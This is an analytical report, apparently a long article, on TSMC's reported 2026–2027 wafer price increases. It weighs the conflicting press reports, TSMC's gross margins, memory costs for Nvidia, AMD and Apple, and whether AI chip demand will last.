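Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. The investment bank Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost $53 per GB in 2027, and says Morgan Stanley's figure for the rack is consistent with a price of about $16.60 per GB (Zafar, *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*). For that much memory, the difference is about $10,500 per GPU, at least 22 times what the wafer increase would add.

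| Change | Per Rubin GPU | Per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers rise by 15% | $154–470 | $11,000–34,000 |
| HBM4 costs $53 per GB instead of $16.60 | $10,500 | $750,000 |

Bernstein's estimate for the whole rack is $9.1 million, $1.3 million more than Morgan Stanley's. HBM accounts for a little over half of the gap. Nvidia's markup on the HBM may explain much of the rest, since Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the higher memory prices on to its customers. The 2027 memory price is a forecast, but even if Bernstein is wrong by half, the memory increase is far larger than the wafer increase.

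The CPUs' memory has also become expensive and scarce. GF Securities estimated that the 55 TB of low-power memory in a rack would cost about $1.2 million, according to TrendForce. At $8 per GB, which SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia paid early in 2026, it would have cost $440,000. TrendForce expected memory makers to supply only about 60% of what Nvidia wanted, and reported that Nvidia might halve the amount in each rack. Halving it would save about $610,000 per rack, at least 18 times what the wafer price increase would add.

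### Will Nvidia absorb the increase?

Nvidia could easily pay the whole increase itself. On a GPU that sells for $55,000, an extra cost of $154 to $470 would lower the gross margin by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

Whether Nvidia passes the increase on to its customers depends less on its costs than on the shortage. When a company can sell everything it can make, the most it can charge depends on what its customers will pay, and a higher production cost does not change that. If Nvidia already charges as much as its customers will pay, TSMC's increase comes out of Nvidia's profit. If it has been charging less, it could have raised its prices anyway, and the wafer increase gives it a convenient reason. The wafer price does not determine what a cloud provider pays in either case.

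Large AI orders may also face the steepest increases. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics chip market, puts the base increases for 2027 at 5% to 10%, with a reported premium of 10% to 15% on high-performance computing orders beyond a customer's forecast. Suppose a customer forecast 100 wafers and then ordered 150. With a 10% base increase and a 15% premium, it would pay 10% more for the first 100 wafers and 25% more for the other 50, or 15% more on average. A phone maker whose orders matched its forecast would pay 10% more.

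Supply-chain sources quoted by 杨 in September expected designers of high-end GPUs and custom chips to be most able to pass on higher prices. Makers of cheaper consumer chips face more competition and may not recover the full increase. Chip designers said packaging, substrates, materials and memory were also getting more expensive, so their price increases in 2027 will rarely have a single cause.

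Google and Amazon are in a different position from Nvidia's customers because they design accelerators mostly for their own use. A higher wafer price therefore raises the cost of their own data centres, and design partners such as Broadcom may add a margin on top. The two companies must then either charge more for cloud services or accept a lower profit on them.

### AMD's reported 10% rise

In September 2026, Wallstreetcn reported that AMD would raise its prices by about 10% from the fourth quarter to pass on a similar increase from TSMC. The rise would cover AI accelerators, consumer graphics chips and motherboard chipsets. Wallstreetcn's source was ChannelGate, a supply-chain news account, and AMD had not confirmed the information. The sources did not mention AMD's Ryzen PC processors, although some headlines referred to AMD's whole range.

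Wallstreetcn called this a full pass-through because the two percentages match, but in dollars, AMD's prices would rise by much more than its costs. AMD (2026) reported a gross margin of 54% for the second quarter, so a product that sells for $100 costs about $46 to make on average. If all $46 went to TSMC, a 10% increase would cost AMD $4.60, and AMD would charge $10 more. TSMC's wafers are only part of the $46. If they were 40% of it, the extra cost would be $1.84.

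The same arithmetic applies to any company that sells its chips for more than they cost to make. A 10% rise in wafer prices adds less than 10% to the cost of a chip that also contains memory and packaging, and the increase is an even smaller share of the selling price. So if AMD did raise its prices by 10%, it was covering other costs too, or using strong demand to earn more.

Memory is the most likely of those other costs. TechRadar's *AMD may be planning a 'price adjustment' of its GPUs and CPUs* reported the rise as industry chatter and linked it to the memory shortage. Memory also caused AMD's earlier increases. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that AMD had absorbed one round of higher costs before telling its partners to expect a 10% price rise on graphics cards. TrendForce attributed a further rise in July 2026 to graphics memory, after the contracts that had kept AMD's memory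 costs stable through 2025 expired.

AMD's results show little sign that it is struggling with higher wafer prices. Its gross margin rose from 53% in the first quarter of 2026 to 54% in the second, despite TSMC's reported price increase in January. AMD expected about 56% in the third quarter, on a measure that leaves out some accounting charges. Part of the improvement is probably due to profitable data centre chips making up a growing share of its sales.

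Other processors have become more expensive too, and scarcity explains these increases better than TSMC's prices do. Commercial Times reported that prices had risen by 5% to 10% for consumer CPUs since March 2026 and by 10% to 20% for server CPUs, according to Club386's *Intel and AMD CPU prices are increasing by up to 20%* (2026). A 15% rise in the wafer price can't account for a 20% rise in the price of a chip. Intel, which makes many of its processors in its own factories, also announced an increase of about 10% on PC processors for October, its third since late 2025.

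### Phone chips

Phone chip designers reportedly faced larger wafer price increases in 2025 than the one reported in May 2026. PhoneArena, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, wrote that MediaTek was paying 24% more and Qualcomm 16% more for N3P wafers, but it was unclear which earlier prices the newspaper was using for comparison. If they were prices for N3E, which both companies had used for their previous flagship chips, the increases include the added cost of a better process and do not show how much TSMC raised the price of the same product.

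Those increases would add $6 to $9 to the cost of a $39 die. The price of a phone can rise by more than that, because each company in the supply chain may add its margin to the higher cost. If a chip designer keeps a gross margin of 50% and a phone maker keeps one of 30%, a $5.80 increase in the cost of the die adds $11.60 to the price of the chip and $16.60 to the price of the phone. Apple designs its own processors and buys the wafers directly from TSMC, so only one margin applies. If that margin were also 30%, the price of the phone would rise by about $8.30.

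Companies sometimes lose margin when their costs rise. In the simplest textbook model, a seller without direct competitors faces a straight-line demand curve. If a is the price at which nobody would buy and c is the cost of one more unit, the most profitable price is (a + c) ÷ 2. When c rises by $6, the seller raises the price by only $3 and pays the other $3 itself, because a larger increase would lose too many sales.

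This model fits phones and PCs better than AI accelerators, because demand limited phone and PC sales more than supply did in 2026. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that PC sales had slowed because higher memory and component costs had reduced demand, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD was planning for PC unit sales to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. A chip designer can therefore lose money from rising costs even if it passes on every dollar to its customers.

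### What did Apple call unavoidable?

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told the Wall Street Journal in June 2026 that price increases were "unavoidable". He was talking about memory and storage chips, according to Reuters' *Apple to raise prices due to memory chip shortage* (2026). Culpium quoted the remark directly after writing that TSMC's clients could pass its price rises on to their own customers, so readers could easily mistake it for a comment on wafer prices.

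Fortune (2026) reported that by late July Apple had raised the prices of Macs, iPads, HomePods, the Apple TV and the Vision Pro, and that analysts expected the iPhone to follow. It also blamed memory, for which Apple now competes with AI data centres.

Memory got the attention because it can add more to the cost of a phone than the wafer price rise does. If low-power memory goes from $8 to $10 per GB, a phone with 12 GB costs $24 more to make, roughly four times what a 15% rise in the price of its processor's wafer would add. The $8 is an estimate of Nvidia's price, and a phone maker may pay a different one, but memory rose by much more than $2 per GB in many contracts. Apple probably pays more for its 3nm wafers, and some of that may be in its new prices, but nothing Cook said in June supports treating it as the main reason for them.

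### Is price or the number of wafers the tighter limit?

For AI companies, the number of wafers matters much more than their price. Suppose that everything in a Rubin GPU except the 3nm wafer, including HBM and packaging, costs $25,000, somewhat more than Bernstein's memory price implies. Even at 6.4 GPUs per wafer, Nvidia would earn a gross profit of about $170,000 from each wafer. A 15% price rise would reduce that profit by $3,000, while failing to get the wafer would eliminate it, provided Nvidia had the memory and packaging to finish the GPUs.

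Cloud providers are in a similar position. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that these companies would spend even more if the supply of logic and memory chips weren't holding them back. With a fixed budget of $1 billion, a cloud provider could buy 128 Rubin racks at $7.8 million each. The increase in wafer prices would reduce that number by one or two, even if Nvidia raised its price enough to protect its margin. A 10% cut in GPU supply would reduce it by 13.

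Memory is the only component whose price could noticeably reduce the amount of AI computing. At Bernstein's figure of $9.1 million per rack, the same budget buys 110 racks, 18 fewer than before. Companies that can borrow or raise more money will make up the difference, but a smaller cloud company may not be able to.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may also run out before wafers do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity, and that Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than the four combined. AI companies could still take wafers from phone makers in 2026, but there were almost no other HBM buyers to take memory from.

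If a wafer makes 19 Rubins rather than six, the 30,000 wafers a month that TSMC reportedly plans to add by mid-2027 could make about 580,000 GPUs a month. Those GPUs would need more than 4.6 million stacks of HBM.

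## Did the price rise happen?

TSMC probably charged some customers more for 3nm wafers in the second half of 2026, but nothing published by early December shows that the rise reached 15%. Later reports give figures from 3% to more than 20%, partly because they describe different wafers, years and companies.

### The reports since May

The table lists the later reports under the outlet that appears to have published each one first. TSMC has confirmed none of them.

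| Date (2026) | Outlet | What would cost more | Size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Culpium | 7nm and newer | About 5–10% | Already in force for some |
| Mid-July | Economic Daily News | Mature nodes | Single digits | January 2027 |
| 21 July | Nikkei Asia | 7nm and newer | 5–10% | Start of 2027 |
| 21 July | Nikkei Asia | HPC orders beyond the customer's forecast | A further 10–15% | 2027 |
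| 21 July | Nikkei Asia | 12nm, 16nm and 28nm | Up to 10% | Start of 2027 |
| 30 August | Wallstreetcn | All nodes | 10–15% | In stages from late 2026 |
| 23 September | DIGITIMES | Most nodes, with the largest rises at 2nm and 3nm | 3–6% | January 2027 |
| 17 November | Commercial Times | Wafers from several foundries | 10% to over 20% | 2027 |

Culpium spoke to several people over months and was the first to report that the increases went well beyond 3nm. TSMC had told clients that prices would rise for 7nm and all more advanced nodes. Those nodes brought in 75% of its wafer revenue in the first quarter, three times as much as 3nm alone. Some customers were already paying more, and TSMC had instructed others to include the higher price in their purchase orders. That instruction is stronger evidence than anything in the May report, because a company doesn't usually ask customers to change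 their orders for a price it is still considering.

In July the Economic Daily News reported that TSMC had notified several chip designers of price rises for mature nodes, whose prices it had not raised for over three years. Relaying this report, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026) mentions in passing that TSMC "continues to raise prices" for nodes such as 3nm.

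According to Reuters, Nikkei Asia reported a week later, citing multiple sources, that TSMC had finished negotiating its 2027 prices with customers after talks in June and July. The base increase would vary by customer and product.

The "up to 25%" in Shilov's headline is the sum of the 10% base increase and the 15% premium on extra orders, so it applies only to the extra wafers. If the premium applied to the already raised price, the total increase would be 26.5% (1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265).

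The August figure is the least reliable. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* has a question mark in its headline and attributes the 10% to 15% to market expectations, without saying whose. Its own details contradict that figure, with rises of only 5% to 10% for 2nm and 5nm and at most 10% for mature nodes. Samsung had raised its 4nm and 5nm prices by 10% to 15% in July, so the headline may apply Samsung's figure to TSMC. The article also gives TSMC's investment budget as $52 billion to $56 billion, a range TSMC had replaced six weeks earlier.

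Citing TrendForce and the investment bank Nomura, 董 also wrote in the same article that TSMC had completed a round of price talks in the middle of the year and raised the price of certain scarce 3nm processes by up to 15% for the second half, with a further 5% to 10% to follow by early 2027. This is the only later account that treats the 15% rise as something TSMC had already done. However, the figures match those in the May report, which TrendForce's news desk had summarized, so part of this passage may come from the same unnamed sources. Nomura could have checked the figure with its own contacts, but 董 does not say how it knew.

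DIGITIMES published the lowest figures in September. Its supply-chain sources said that TSMC had settled on increases of 3% to 6% and would negotiate prices for mature and specialised processes case by case, according to 杨. The increase applies to "wafer out" prices, the prices of finished wafers as they leave the factory. If this is taken literally, a wafer that TSMC started in October and finished in January would already cost more.

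According to 黃 (2026) in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*, TrendForce's researchers that same month listed higher foundry prices among the reasons for TSMC's good prospects in 2027. They gave no percentage in that passage, but it comes from a market report by the firm's research side, so it is stronger evidence than another digest by its news desk.

### The 20% in November

The highest figure comes from Taiwanese chip designers, who received notices in November that prices would rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027. For this figure, TechSpot links to Commercial Times, the source of the May report. *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成* (黃, 2026) pointed out that the range was clearly higher than Nikkei's and quoted designers who called the increases far larger than in the past.

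The designers said TSMC was among the foundries raising prices, but the range covers all of those foundries, and nobody attributed the 20% to TSMC or its 3nm wafers. TrendForce forecast increases of 5% to 20% across the foundry industry, with the largest on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, which foundries use for old processes. The notices of the largest increases therefore probably came from other foundries or concerned much simpler chips.

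The designers expected to lose 4 to 5 percentage points of gross margin if they kept their selling prices unchanged. Suppose a designer has a gross margin of 50% and wafers make up 60% of its production cost. It spends $30 on wafers for every $100 of sales, so a 15% rise in wafer prices would cost it $4.50, or 4.5 points of margin. A 6% rise, the most that DIGITIMES reported for TSMC, would cost it only 1.8 points. The designers' estimate therefore also implies that at least some of their suppliers were raising prices by well over 6%.

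The designers also had little time, because a wafer that becomes more expensive in January turns into a finished chip in March or April. They wanted to agree new prices with their own customers before April. TechSpot reported that some were prepared to drop cheap products and use their wafers for more valuable chips.

TechSpot's headline about paying in advance refers to a separate story. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, citing industry sources, reported that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer after examining its balance sheet, past defaults and business outlook. Customers have to pay cash for any part of an order above the limit.

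Having to pay early costs a customer money even though the wafer price stays the same. If a customer borrows at 8% a year to pay six months earlier, its wafers cost about 4% more, as much as the price rise DIGITIMES reported. Young AI companies with large orders and little cash are the most likely to exceed their limits, and they usually pay the highest interest rates.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* is about the price of advanced packaging, not wafers. A buyer of AI accelerators could face both that increase and the one on 3nm wafers, while a phone maker that doesn't use CoWoS would avoid the packaging increase.

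### Which reports conflict?

Nikkei and DIGITIMES disagree about TSMC's prices from January 2027, and their ranges overlap only between 5% and 6%. Both could be right if DIGITIMES reported average rises for each node and Nikkei reported quotes to individual customers, because an average rise of 6% can include a 10% rise for one customer. Negotiations might also have continued after July, although Nikkei reported that they were over. Neither outlet described its figures precisely enough to settle this.

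Culpium and Nikkei seem to conflict about timing. Culpium wrote in June that the increases would take effect in the second half of 2026 and that some already had, while Nikkei reported increases starting in 2027. The simplest explanation is that they describe two successive increases, as the May report did. Some of Culpium's sources may instead have heard the opening offers for 2027, since TSMC began those talks in June, but that cannot explain why some customers were already paying more.

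TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reported in July that TSMC had kept its prices "relatively steady until now". This is hard to reconcile with Culpium's account, or with the January 2026 increase that several Taiwanese newspapers had reported. Even with those increases, wafer prices would look steady compared with memory prices, which had increased fivefold by TechSpot's count.

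The price a customer should expect to pay varies widely between reports. The next table applies the reported increases in turn to a 3nm wafer that cost $20,000 in mid-2026.

| Reports assumed to be right | Price in early 2027 |
|---|---|
| DIGITIMES only | $20,600–21,200 |
| Nikkei only | $21,000–22,000 |
| Culpium, then DIGITIMES | $21,630–23,320 |
| Culpium, then Nikkei | $22,050–24,200 |
| May report, with the full 15% | $24,150–25,300 |

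The May report gives the largest price rises, and its range barely overlaps with the others. Its forecast for 2027 is better supported than its figure for 2026. Nikkei later reported the same 5% to 10% rise for 2027, apparently from its own sources, and DIGITIMES at least agreed that 3nm would be among the nodes with the largest increases. Culpium also reported that prices rose in late 2026, but gave a lower range. But its sources contradicted each other and its range covers several nodes, so a few 3nm customers could still have paid 15% more.

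### TSMC's reply

TSMC told Culpium in June that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic", and repeated the statement to Reuters in July. 黃 quoted a Chinese version of it in November. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* accurately described the July reply as neither a confirmation nor a denial.

TSMC gave the same reply to reports of very different increases, so Culpium read too much into it by calling it "a tacit admission". In June, the chief financial officer told the BBC that he "does not rule out" increases. That is a little more informative, since a company with no such plans could have ruled them out.

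### What the gross margin can show

TSMC's financial results are the only public check on the reports that does not depend on unnamed sources. A price rise would increase the gross margin in those results if production costs stayed the same.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Production cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 66.2% | $12.1 billion |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 67.7% | $13.0 billion |
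| Third | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | $15.7 billion |
| Fourth (forecast) | $52.3–54.3 billion | 65–67% | About $18.1 billion |

The margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, when the 15% rise was supposed to begin. This is weaker evidence against the rise than it seems, because an increase on one node has a smaller effect on the margin of the whole company.

If wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's revenue, 3nm wafers brought in $13.1 billion in the third quarter. If the price of all those wafers had already risen 15%, they would have brought in $11.4 billion at the old price, or $1.7 billion less. TSMC's total revenue would then have been $45.0 billion, and with the same production cost of $15.7 billion, its gross margin would have been 65.1%. The full rise would therefore have lifted the margin by about 1.3 points.

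The table repeats this calculation for smaller rises, and for rises across all the advanced nodes, which made up 79% of wafer revenue.

| Price rise included in third-quarter revenue | Extra revenue | Effect on gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on 3nm | $0.6 billion | 0.5 points |
| 10% on 3nm | $1.2 billion | 0.9 points |
| 15% on 3nm | $1.7 billion | 1.3 points |
| 5% on 7nm and newer | $1.5 billion | 1.1 points |
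| 10% on 7nm and newer | $2.9 billion | 2.2 points |

TSMC would have gained nearly the same amount from the full 15% rise on 3nm as from the 5% rise on all advanced nodes that Culpium reported. Even if TSMC published the exact amount, it would not show which report was right.

Early 2nm production had a larger effect in the other direction. TSMC had expected 2nm to take 3 to 4 points off the margin, which could easily hide a price rise.

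2nm went from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If 2nm took 3.5 points off the margin in the third quarter, and its effect was proportional to its share of revenue, it took off about 1.3 points in the second. Its effect then grew by 2.2 points between the quarters, but the margin fell by only 1.3. By this rough estimate, everything else together, including any price rise, added about 0.9 points.

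Part of that came from the exchange rate. TSMC earns mostly US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars, so its margin improves when the Taiwan dollar weakens. Its third-quarter revenue grew by 17.6% in Taiwan dollars but only 16.2% in US dollars, so the Taiwan dollar was about 1.2% weaker than in the second quarter. That would have added at most 0.4 percentage points to the margin, and less if some production costs are in other currencies.

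A 5% price rise on 3nm would account for the remaining half a point of margin. Lower costs could also account for all of it, because TSMC was making its factories more productive and sharing capacity between nodes. A full 15% rise is possible too, but then something else, such as more expensive materials or the factories abroad, would have had to lower the margin by 0.8 points. On these assumptions, a smaller rise fits the accounts more easily. New processes are usually least profitable at the start, so 2nm may have cost TSMC more in the second quarter than the calculation allows. That would leave even less room for a large price rise in the third.

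### Could the increase have arrived before or after the third quarter?

If some customers were already paying more by June, as Culpium reported, the second quarter's results should include part of the price rise. TSMC's margin rose by 1.5 points that quarter. Exchange rates don't explain this, since TSMC reported the same 12.0% growth in Taiwan and US dollars. For higher prices alone to explain it, prices would have had to rise by an average of 4.6% across everything TSMC sells, including packaging and old nodes, so fuller factories and lower costs probably account for most of the margin increase.

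The January increase doesn't help explain the change, because all three quarters include it. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed an expectation that higher prices could keep TSMC's sales flat or slightly up in the first quarter, which is normally weak. Sales rose 6.5%. A price rise could explain that, but so could customers buying more wafers.

The rise could also have come too late to show up in the third quarter, because TSMC may have charged the old price for orders it had already accepted. If so, the fourth-quarter results will be a better test. The forecast for that quarter is too vague to be one, because its gross margin range is 2 points wide, more than the whole effect of a 15% rise on 3nm. According to 张's transcript, TSMC expected the margin to fall slightly because of 2nm and its overseas factories, with cost improvements offsetting part of the fall. The company did not mention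 prices as a factor, but it never discusses them.

Revenue per wafer would be a more direct test, but TSMC doesn't publish the number of 3nm wafers it sells. Its 3nm revenue grew 28%, from about $10.3 billion in the second quarter to $13.1 billion in the third. Unofficial capacity figures suggest that output grew too, but they are too imprecise to show how much of the increase came from output and how much from revenue per wafer. If TSMC billed customers for 150,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and 170,000 in the third, output and revenue per wafer each grew by 13%. If it billed for 135,000 and then 172,000, output explains the whole increase. Both pairs are compatible with the reported capacity. Revenue per wafer can also rise without any price increase when customers move from N3E to the more expensive N3P.

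### Culpium's estimate of the gain

In June, Culpium estimated that an average price rise of 5% would improve TSMC's full-year gross margin for 2026 by "2 percentage points or more". It expected revenue of about $160 billion that year, including $85 billion in the second half, and assumed that close to $70 billion of this would come from products with higher prices.

The first steps are reasonable. A 5% rise on $70 billion is $3.5 billion, or about 2.2% of the year's revenue. But this adds less than 2.2 points to the gross margin, because the margin is a share of revenue, which also rises. For example, a company with sales of $100 and production costs of $34 has a gross margin of 66%. If it raises prices by 2.2%, its sales become $102.20 while its costs stay the same, so its margin rises to 66.7%.

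The extra $3.5 billion would add only about 0.75 percentage points to TSMC's full-year margin and about 1.4 points to its margin in the second half, when customers would pay the higher prices. To gain 2 points over the full year, TSMC would need about $10 billion in extra revenue, which means raising the price of those $70 billion of products by 14% instead of 5%.

TSMC's sales have since grown faster than Culpium expected. Its October forecast implies revenue of about $176 billion for the year and $100 billion for the second half. If 80% of the second-half revenue came from products whose prices had risen 5%, the increase would add close to $4 billion in revenue but still raise the full-year margin by less than 0.8 points.

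## Will the demand last?

Demand for 3nm wafers will probably exceed supply through 2027, but it is likely to be smaller than customers' orders suggest. In the last chip shortage, many orders disappeared as soon as supply improved, and TSMC did not foresee how far its sales would fall.

### How a shortage inflates orders

When a supplier can't fill every order, a customer that orders more than it needs may receive roughly the right amount. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this "shortage gaming" in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a paper on why orders swing more than sales do.

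Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, its customers need 120, and it fills the same share of every order. Each customer gets 83% of its order, so together they order 144. The foundry can now fill only 69%, so they order 173. The real shortage is still 20 wafers, but orders exceed output by 73. If the foundry then raises output to 120, the customers have enough and cancel the other 53 wafers. Orders fall by 31% even though nobody is using fewer chips.

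Cautious stockpiling has a similar effect. A phone maker that uses 100 wafers a month might decide to hold three months of stock instead of two. If it builds up the extra stock over four months, it orders 125 wafers a month during that time. When it feels safe again and runs the extra stock down at the same speed, it orders 75 a month.

TSMC doesn't simply fill the same share of every order, and customers that pay in advance have less reason to exaggerate their needs. But the reported premium on orders beyond a customer's forecast could make forecasts less reliable, because unless the forecast is binding, the cheapest way to avoid the premium is to forecast too much.

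### The boom and slump of 2021 to 2023

The pandemic increased sales of PCs, phones and servers, and by 2021 chips were scarce. In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC would raise prices by roughly 10% for its most advanced chips and about 20% for older ones. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Time magazine in October that somebody in the supply chain was accumulating chips. He had staff look for the customers responsible.

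Phone and PC sales weakened in 2022, when many companies had more chips than they could use. Nvidia, which had too many gaming GPUs, announced charges of about $1.3 billion that August, mainly for excess stock. The table uses TSMC's annual reports. Revenue per wafer is calculated from them and includes revenue from packaging and other services.

| Year | Revenue | Wafers shipped | Revenue per wafer | Gross margin |
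|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $56.8 billion | 14.2 million | $4,000 | 51.6% |
| 2022 | $75.9 billion | 15.3 million | $5,000 | 59.6% |
| 2023 | $69.3 billion | 12.0 million | $5,800 | 54.4% |
| 2024 | $90.1 billion | 12.9 million | $7,000 | 56.1% |

TSMC shipped 22% fewer wafers in 2023 than in 2022. Its factories ran at roughly 75% of their capacity of about 16 million wafers, after being essentially full the year before. Quarterly revenue fell 22% from its peak in the third quarter of 2022 to its low in the second quarter of 2023.

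Revenue per wafer kept rising during the slump, which makes a general price cut very unlikely. It does not prove that TSMC raised its prices, because much of the increase came from customers moving to newer, more expensive nodes. TSMC's margin fell mainly because a half-empty factory costs almost as much to run as a full one.

TSMC's early forecasts for 2023 were too optimistic. In October 2022, Wei expected the company to grow in 2023 even if the rest of the chip industry shrank. TSMC lowered that forecast several times, and by July 2023 it expected revenue to fall by about 10%. Revenue fell by 9%.

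### How TSMC checks its customers' forecasts

Wei told analysts in July 2026 that every customer tells TSMC the truth about its needs, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He said this was because chief executives have to be aggressive. Honest forecasts can also overlap. If two chip designers each expect to win 60% of a cloud provider's order for a million accelerators, together they will ask TSMC for enough wafers to make 1.2 million.

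TSMC therefore plans on its own, lower estimate of demand. TSMC says it checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. In October it also sent its own teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supply. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud providers were well prepared, according to 张. TSMC also considers the cloud providers' finances and spending plans, 박 reported.

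TSMC's managers had been less worried about electricity in the United States than in Taiwan. According to a summary of the January call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, they said that the big cloud providers had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the company's wafers were the main bottleneck.

These checks are better than trusting the order book. A site visit can show that a data centre can't use its chips yet because it has no power connection, but not whether its AI services will earn enough to pay for the next data centre. TSMC also gets much of its information from cloud providers that want more chips. Its search for stockpilers in 2021 did not prevent the slump.

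The best sign that customers were not hoarding accelerators in early 2026 was that GPU rental prices rose, which would be strange if companies had many unused chips. Rental prices would probably be among the first to fall if companies began to accumulate unused chips.

### The case for lasting demand

TSMC has repeatedly raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth in US dollars, from close to 30% in January to slightly over 40% in July and about 44% in October. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was also becoming more open about the bargaining power its technology gives it.

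Monthly sales support the latest forecast. October revenue was a record NT$586.9 billion, up 14.7% from September and 59.7% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). That was about 34% of the revenue TSMC expects for the quarter, according to 黃's *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (2026). As of early December, TSMC had not published its November revenue.

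These figures are weak evidence of new orders, because TSMC had started most of the wafers it billed in October before doubts about AI spending emerged in the autumn.

Wei said in July that demand would be very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but that he was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip in between. His forecast does not rule out a slump like the one in 2023, which lasted about a year. In September, 杨 relayed a DIGITIMES report that TSMC's order visibility extended to 2030. Order visibility means that a company has some idea of what its customers will want, which is much weaker than a contract. The same article put order visibility at three to five months for Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry that was also short of capacity.

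In January TSMC forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by an average of 55% to 59% a year over five years. In July Wei declined to give a new number but said growth would be "stronger and stronger and stronger". Four more years of growth at 55% would take accelerator revenue from about $22 billion in 2025 to $127 billion, more than TSMC's total revenue in 2025. Buyers would also have to pay for memory, buildings and electricity, so AI services would need to earn several times that amount for the spending to last.

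Wei argued in October that wider use of open AI models would increase demand for advanced chips by making AI cheaper. This is plausible, but it requires AI use to grow faster than the computing needed for each task falls.

### The doubts of autumn 2026

TSMC reported its record third quarter during a sell-off. Its shares fell despite the results, according to Deutscher (2026) in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*. Investors worried about the returns on AI spending, higher interest rates and calls to slow the development of AI, and shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron dropped sharply the same day, 박 reported.

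The fall continued in November. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St. Taiwan's main share index did better. On 2 December it was 4.7% lower than a month earlier but up 42% for the year, according to The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026).

Financing is probably the most serious of these worries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for many of their data centres out of profits from other businesses, but some of the fastest-growing buyers depend on investors and lenders. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, both fell sharply in the week of TSMC's results, according to 张. The fall in its bonds matters more for chip demand because it makes new borrowing more expensive.

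OpenAI also needs outside money. Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was larger than its revenue, according to The Next Web, so it can keep buying computing power at this rate only while investors are willing to pay for it.

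Some chip companies also invest in their own customers. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, asked in July whether TSMC would do the same, and Wei said TSMC had no such arrangements. If a chip designer invests in an AI company that spends the money on the designer's chips, part of the demand depends on the designer's own cash. When chip sales fall, the designer has less to invest, and its customers buy even fewer chips.

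Data-centre delays could reduce orders even if money is available. A cloud provider waiting a year for a power connection has no use for accelerators until it is connected, and by then newer ones will be on sale. JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan asked TSMC about such delays in July, as did another analyst in October. In November, Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow construction. TSMC's inspections found no serious problem, but the company has not published the number of sites it visited.

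In October, Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting sales to consumers and other price-sensitive buyers, and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. But the company still saw no sign of weaker demand for AI chips.

On 23 November, DIGITIMES reported that Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, had similarly said that short-term swings did not change the industry's growth trend. He was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, so he was unlikely to say otherwise.

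TSMC is more exposed to AI than it was in the last slump. AI processors for servers were about 6% of its revenue in 2023, when phones and PCs caused most of the fall. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing (HPC) accounted for 68%. If AI spending fell by a third, phone chip sales could not make up for it.

### Why falling shares take time to reach TSMC

A fall in share prices can reduce wafer orders only indirectly. It makes raising money harder, which may lead an AI company to rent less computing power. The chip designer orders fewer wafers only after the AI company's cloud provider cuts its spending plans and orders fewer accelerators. Each of these companies will usually complete its existing contracts and half-finished projects first. TSMC also finishes and bills the wafers it has already started, which takes another few months.

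TSMC's revenue dropped about a year after chip stocks began falling in 2022. The PHLX semiconductor index fell by around 35% in the first half of that year, but TSMC's revenue kept growing until the third quarter and dropped sharply only in the first quarter of 2023. A similar delay after the sell-off of autumn 2026 would mean weaker revenue in the second half of 2027.

Customers waiting for wafers could delay the effect further. If demand is 40% above supply, the middle of the range an analyst suggested in July, orders would have to fall by 29% before TSMC had idle capacity. The margin would be smaller if customers were ordering more than they need. If they need only 15% more than TSMC can make, a 13% fall in their needs would be enough to remove the shortage.

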